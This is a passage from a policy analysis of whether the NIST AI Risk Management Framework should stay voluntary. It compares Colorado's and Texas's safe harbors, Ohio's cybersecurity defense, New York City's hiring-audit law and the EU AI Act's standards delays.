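The AI RMF has no passing score, so a judge would have to set one. The lender could produce a document for every subcategory, and the state's expert could still point out that the lender measured the gap in approvals and did nothing to reduce it.

Colorado partly solved this problem by letting its attorney general write rules on what a company had to show for the presumption and the defense. Companies could then have known the requirements before anyone sued, but the attorney general would have been setting the terms of a defense against his own lawsuits. Texas's HB 149 doesn't direct anyone to define substantial compliance, and the advisory council it created can't issue binding guidance, so companies there would have to wait for a court to define it.

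The closest precedent is Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, which covers cybersecurity. When victims of a data breach sue a company for inadequate security, the company has an affirmative defense if its written security program "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The recognized frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and more specific options such as NIST's catalog of security controls. What counts as reasonable depends on factors including the company's size and resources.

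Ohio's defense is worth more to a company than the AI versions in Colorado's act and HB 149 because it applies to lawsuits by the people harmed, which can involve thousands of plaintiffs. Ohio also handles revisions better, giving companies a year to comply with the new version of a framework. The two AI laws point to the newest version with no grace period, so a company could in principle lose its protection on the day NIST publishes an update.

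After eight years, there is little evidence about how well the Ohio law works. No company appears to have won a published decision using the defense. The law could still be useful, because proving an affirmative defense usually takes evidence that emerges late in a case, and most data breach lawsuits are dismissed or settled before then. A company with a good security program may well settle for less because of the law, but outsiders can't observe that. There is also no good evidence that Ohio companies improved their security in response. Utah and Connecticut passed their own versions in 2021 without knowing whether the law had reduced breaches in Ohio.

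### Federal proposals to override state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 while that bill was pending, explaining in a message that he did so "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say". Colorado Governor Jared Polis supported the moratorium even though it would have blocked his own state's act. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1.

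President Trump then turned to the courts with a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, including those that mandate bias testing. The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself, since a court has to strike each one down. Driscoll expects HB 149 to survive such challenges better than Colorado's 2024 act would have, because HB 149 bans certain conduct and doesn't tell companies how to manage their systems.

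The Great American AI Act, a more recent proposal to override state AI laws, was still a draft in early December 2026, and Congress had not enacted any general override. An override that blocked HB 149 would remove the NIST defense along with the penalties it protects against, so companies would be no worse off. But if Congress left general consumer protection law in place, Texas could still sue AI companies for deceptive practices, and following NIST's advice would give them no special protection in those suits.

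## Whether a requirement on companies would work

Under a safe harbor, a company can still ignore the framework and accept the legal risk, a choice that a general mandate would remove. The trade associations that praise the AI RMF mostly praise it for being voluntary, but they don't necessarily oppose all binding rules. Microsoft and Okta endorsed the 2023 bill for federal agencies, and one large association has asked Congress to regulate private companies that build or use high-risk AI.

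### What the trade associations want

Ten associations representing banks, carmakers, cable companies and software firms wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on February 12, 2026, about NIST's coming revision of the framework. According to BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026), they argued that the framework works because it is "robust, flexible, voluntary, and risk-based", and asked him to keep its core structure. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. The letter was about the revision, but it is a fair guide to what the signers would say about a mandate.

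NIST wrote the framework for users to adapt. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs most of it, while a bakery with a chatbot that takes cake orders needs very little. If a law required all 72 subcategories, both would have to document all 72, and most of the bakery's work would be wasted. Under a reasonableness test like Colorado's, the bakery could skip that work, but the hospital would be unsure how much was enough. The associations are therefore right that it's hard to make one text both adaptable and enforceable.

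Opponents of a requirement also argue that risks differ by use. In a letter to two senators, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) recommended the framework "in particular for low-risk uses of AI". It quoted its own AI commission, which wanted guidance of this kind to "supplement rules and standards" for such uses. This is a good argument against requiring a bakery to use the framework, but it hardly applies to a hospital.

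BSA accepts that point. In June 2023 it called for a federal law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to assess its impact. Its Senate witness called best-practice documents, including BSA's own, "not enough". Goodloe (2023), testifying for BSA in the House that December, again supported new guardrails for companies with high-risk AI. BSA can support such a law and a voluntary AI RMF without contradiction, because Congress could require impact assessments by statute and leave NIST's document as advice on how to do them.

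The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, objects more broadly that prescriptive rules often do more harm than good when regulators know little about a new technology. That is a reason not to set detailed technical limits for every use of AI, but it is a much weaker reason not to require testing and records, because regulators could use those to learn about the risks.

Small firms are a harder case. The Chamber expects flexible rules to help them compete, and a company with eight employees would certainly feel the cost of a compliance program more than Microsoft. But flexible rules can also be harder to follow. In *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022), a response to NIST's second draft, EPIC objected that NIST had moved specific examples out of the framework. Without them, EPIC argued, a small company must either guess what compliance means or pay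 consultants to find out. Neither side gives a dollar figure for its claim. EPIC's point seems stronger if the framework becomes mandatory, because a wrong guess could then lead to a penalty.

Some trade associations worry about how regulators will use NIST's guidance. In comments to NIST, the Consumer Technology Association warned that regulators in different sectors might apply the same general guideline differently (CTA 2024). SIIA, a software association, urged NIST's AI safety institute to consider the regulatory effect of its voluntary guidance on misuse. Voluntary standards already have some legal effect without a mandate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes them influencing findings of negligence and the size of punitive damages. A statute that stated exactly what the framework was for might reduce uncertainty about how regulators and courts will use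 it.

A mandate could also make companies less willing to help NIST. An engineer who is happy to suggest good practice might say much less if her suggestions could become legal duties for her employer. This is plausible, but there is some evidence against it from Europe. The committee writing standards for the EU AI Act knows that its work will have legal effect, and Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Companies may well take part because the result matters to them, though they may also spend longer arguing over each sentence.

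### What voluntary use leaves out

EPIC's main complaint in 2022 was that companies could ignore the framework, or falsely claim to follow it, "without repercussion". They can ignore it without repercussion, but the complaint about false claims is a little overstated, since a company that lies to customers about its practices can be sued for deception. Such a lie would be hard to prove, though. As the hiring example showed, a company can truthfully claim MEASURE 2.11 while using a biased tool.

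EPIC wanted NIST to put enforcement actions and penalties into the framework. NIST has no power to impose them, so Congress would have to act on that request. When NIST published version 1.0, EPIC wrote in *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that it expected the guidance to improve practices at most businesses but saw an urgent need for regulation or legislation. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, likewise considers voluntary frameworks an insufficient substitute for regulation.

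Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) predicts a race to the bottom, in which companies drop voluntary limits for fear of losing business to less careful rivals. The associations could answer that their members invested in the framework voluntarily. That is some evidence of goodwill, but a company can adopt the AI RMF without giving up any profitable product, so we can't infer from adoption what the company would do if safety became expensive.

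People harmed by AI gain little from voluntary use of the AI RMF. An applicant rejected by the retailer's tool can't demand a test or an explanation under the framework. A mandate wouldn't necessarily help, because if only a regulator could enforce it, as in Colorado and Texas, the applicant would still depend on the regulator to act.

Some critics think the framework is too weak to be worth mandating. EPIC asked NIST to denounce emotion recognition, which claims to read feelings from faces, and systems that infer traits such as sexuality from physical features. It considers both inherently harmful. The AI RMF bans neither, so a company could follow every subcategory and still sell them. For EPIC, a law that only made the framework compulsory would leave out some of the most important rules.

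The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a more optimistic account of how advice becomes law, *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026). It treats voluntary frameworks as a first stage that lets policymakers try out rules before making them law. Liu's example of success is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which became binding on agencies and then spread through government contracts. Liu also describes a failure, the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which began as a voluntary code in 2012. A 2015 draft bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the code, but it never found a sponsor. Industry thought the draft would block innovation, while the Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Watchdog thought it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws.

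Liu attributes the difference to who was required to comply. The White House controls agencies' budgets and can set terms for their suppliers, but it has no similar power over companies in general, and the Cybersecurity Framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure operators. This explains the politics persuasively. Liu's claim that federal use led private companies to adopt the framework is weaker, because Liu gives no figures on adoption before and after federal use began. The route Liu recommends, which starts with government purchasing, would not reach the retailer unless it sold to the government.

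### Counting users

The ten associations told Lutnick that companies had "invested heavily" in the AI RMF. BSA's announcement doesn't give the number of companies or the amount they spent, so we can't tell from it whether a mandate would change much. If nearly every large company already follows the framework closely, a mandate would cost them little and mainly affect the companies that don't. If most have only adopted its terminology, a mandate would cost much more but might also have a greater benefit.

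To distinguish these cases in a survey, researchers would need to ask which subcategories each company applies and check a sample of the documents. If they asked only whether companies use the framework, the bank and the retailer would both answer yes.

Measuring the framework's effect on harm is harder still. Careful companies are probably more likely to adopt it, so they might have fewer incidents even if it did nothing. A convincing study would compare similar companies before and after some of them adopted it. In an early filing, ITI, a technology trade association, suggested testing the framework in practice before its release to see what effect it had. Such a test would still be sensible before making the framework compulsory.

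### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried something close to a loose mandate. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. The law took effect in July 2023, and the city's consumer and worker protection department enforces it with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

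The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In the earlier hiring example, the women's ratio is 0.6 (30 percent divided by 50 percent). Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

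Soon after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants for 13 (about 3 percent). The researchers did not conclude that the remaining employers had broken the law, because some may not have used such tools and some may have sent notices by email.

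Others may have decided that the law didn't cover them. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The retailer could therefore give the ranking and the interview equal weight and avoid the audit, even if the bank had to publish one for the same software. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs the tool's output against other factors. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody can tell whether a missing report is a violation.

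Employers also had a reason not to publish bad audits. The researchers put the largest possible penalty at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a bad audit could cost much more. If employers with bad results were less likely to publish, the published ratios would make the tools look better than they were.

In a later study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

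In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. The law made these gaps public, which is a point in its favor. But 83 percent of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, which can hide a gap. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, and another 100 applicants don't give their sex. The published ratio would be 0.9. If all 100 were women whom the tool rejected, the true selection rate for women would be 90 out of 300, and the true ratio would be 0.6.

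Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, but even the lower figure makes a clean audit much less reassuring. Some audits were even weaker, including ones that used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' results.

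The researchers knew of no enforcement action under New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and cites poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools so that the law would not apply to them. This helped applicants only if the people who replaced the software made fairer decisions, which no one is required to audit.

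Industry can fairly cite New York's mandate as one that produced paperwork and avoidance. Supporters of regulation can fairly answer that the city hardly enforced it, so it didn't properly test whether compulsion works. The comparison still weighs against requiring companies to follow the AI RMF as written, because New York specified which number auditors had to calculate, while MEASURE 2.11 leaves that choice to the company.

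### Duties first, standards second

The EU AI Act puts the duties in the law and leaves the technical detail to harmonized standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. These standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows one has the right to presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement, according to a Council of the EU presentation (2025). It can instead show compliance another way.

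Colorado's 2024 act also paired a duty with a presumption, but it relied on the NIST framework, which NIST did not intend to define compliance. The Europeans are writing new documents for that purpose.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, covers much of the same ground as the AI RMF:

| | AI RMF | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Providers (developers) of high-risk AI |
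| Risks covered | Harm to people, organizations and the environment | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Testing | The organization chooses the tests and documents the results | The provider tests against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand |
| Remaining risk | Within the organization's own tolerance | Low enough to be judged acceptable |
| Who can object | Nobody, under the framework itself | National regulators, who can order changes or fine the provider |

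Like the NIST framework, Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, and the developer of a hiring tool normally checks its own compliance before selling the tool. The main difference is that under the Act, a regulator can reject the developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The EU also places the main duty on the vendor, the company best able to fix the problem. New York could regulate only employers, who usually lease their tools and can't see the training data. Under Article 9, the vendor that sold the same tool to the bank and the retailer would have to deal with the gap between men and women before putting it on the European market.

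The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems, including systems used in hiring and credit, were due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU delayed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review gives the new date as December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

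The standards were late as well. Smith attributes this to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in a large committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. In October 2025 the two main standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that did well in public consultation, and to leave the comments for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary". The change saves time, but a flaw that a company reported could remain in the published standard.

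The standards bodies sent out a draft of the Article 9 standard for consultation in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). A companion standard on quality management is further along. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that voting on it closed on June 11 but lists it as "Not Harmonized", so at that stage following it gave no presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as harmonized from October 14. If that entry is correct, following the standard gives the presumption from that date.

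American opponents of a mandate can reasonably point out that the EU had a law, a formal request for standards and a large committee, and still couldn't tell companies in time how to comply. Congress would face the same problem if it imposed a duty first and asked NIST for the details later.

Supporters can point out that the Digital Omnibus kept the EU AI Act's duties. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, describes the amendments in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* as mainly changes to deadlines that keep the Act's basic approach. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This may make bias testing easier, since missing data was one of the worst problems with New York's audits.

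The delay supports the industry argument about timing better than it supports leaving the framework voluntary forever. A legislature could avoid some of the trouble by starting the duty a fixed period after the standard is finished, but companies would then have a reason to delay it. The EU chose fixed dates, so if the risk management standard isn't ready and officially cited by December 2027, developers will have to comply with Article 9 without the presumption of conformity that the standard was supposed to give them.
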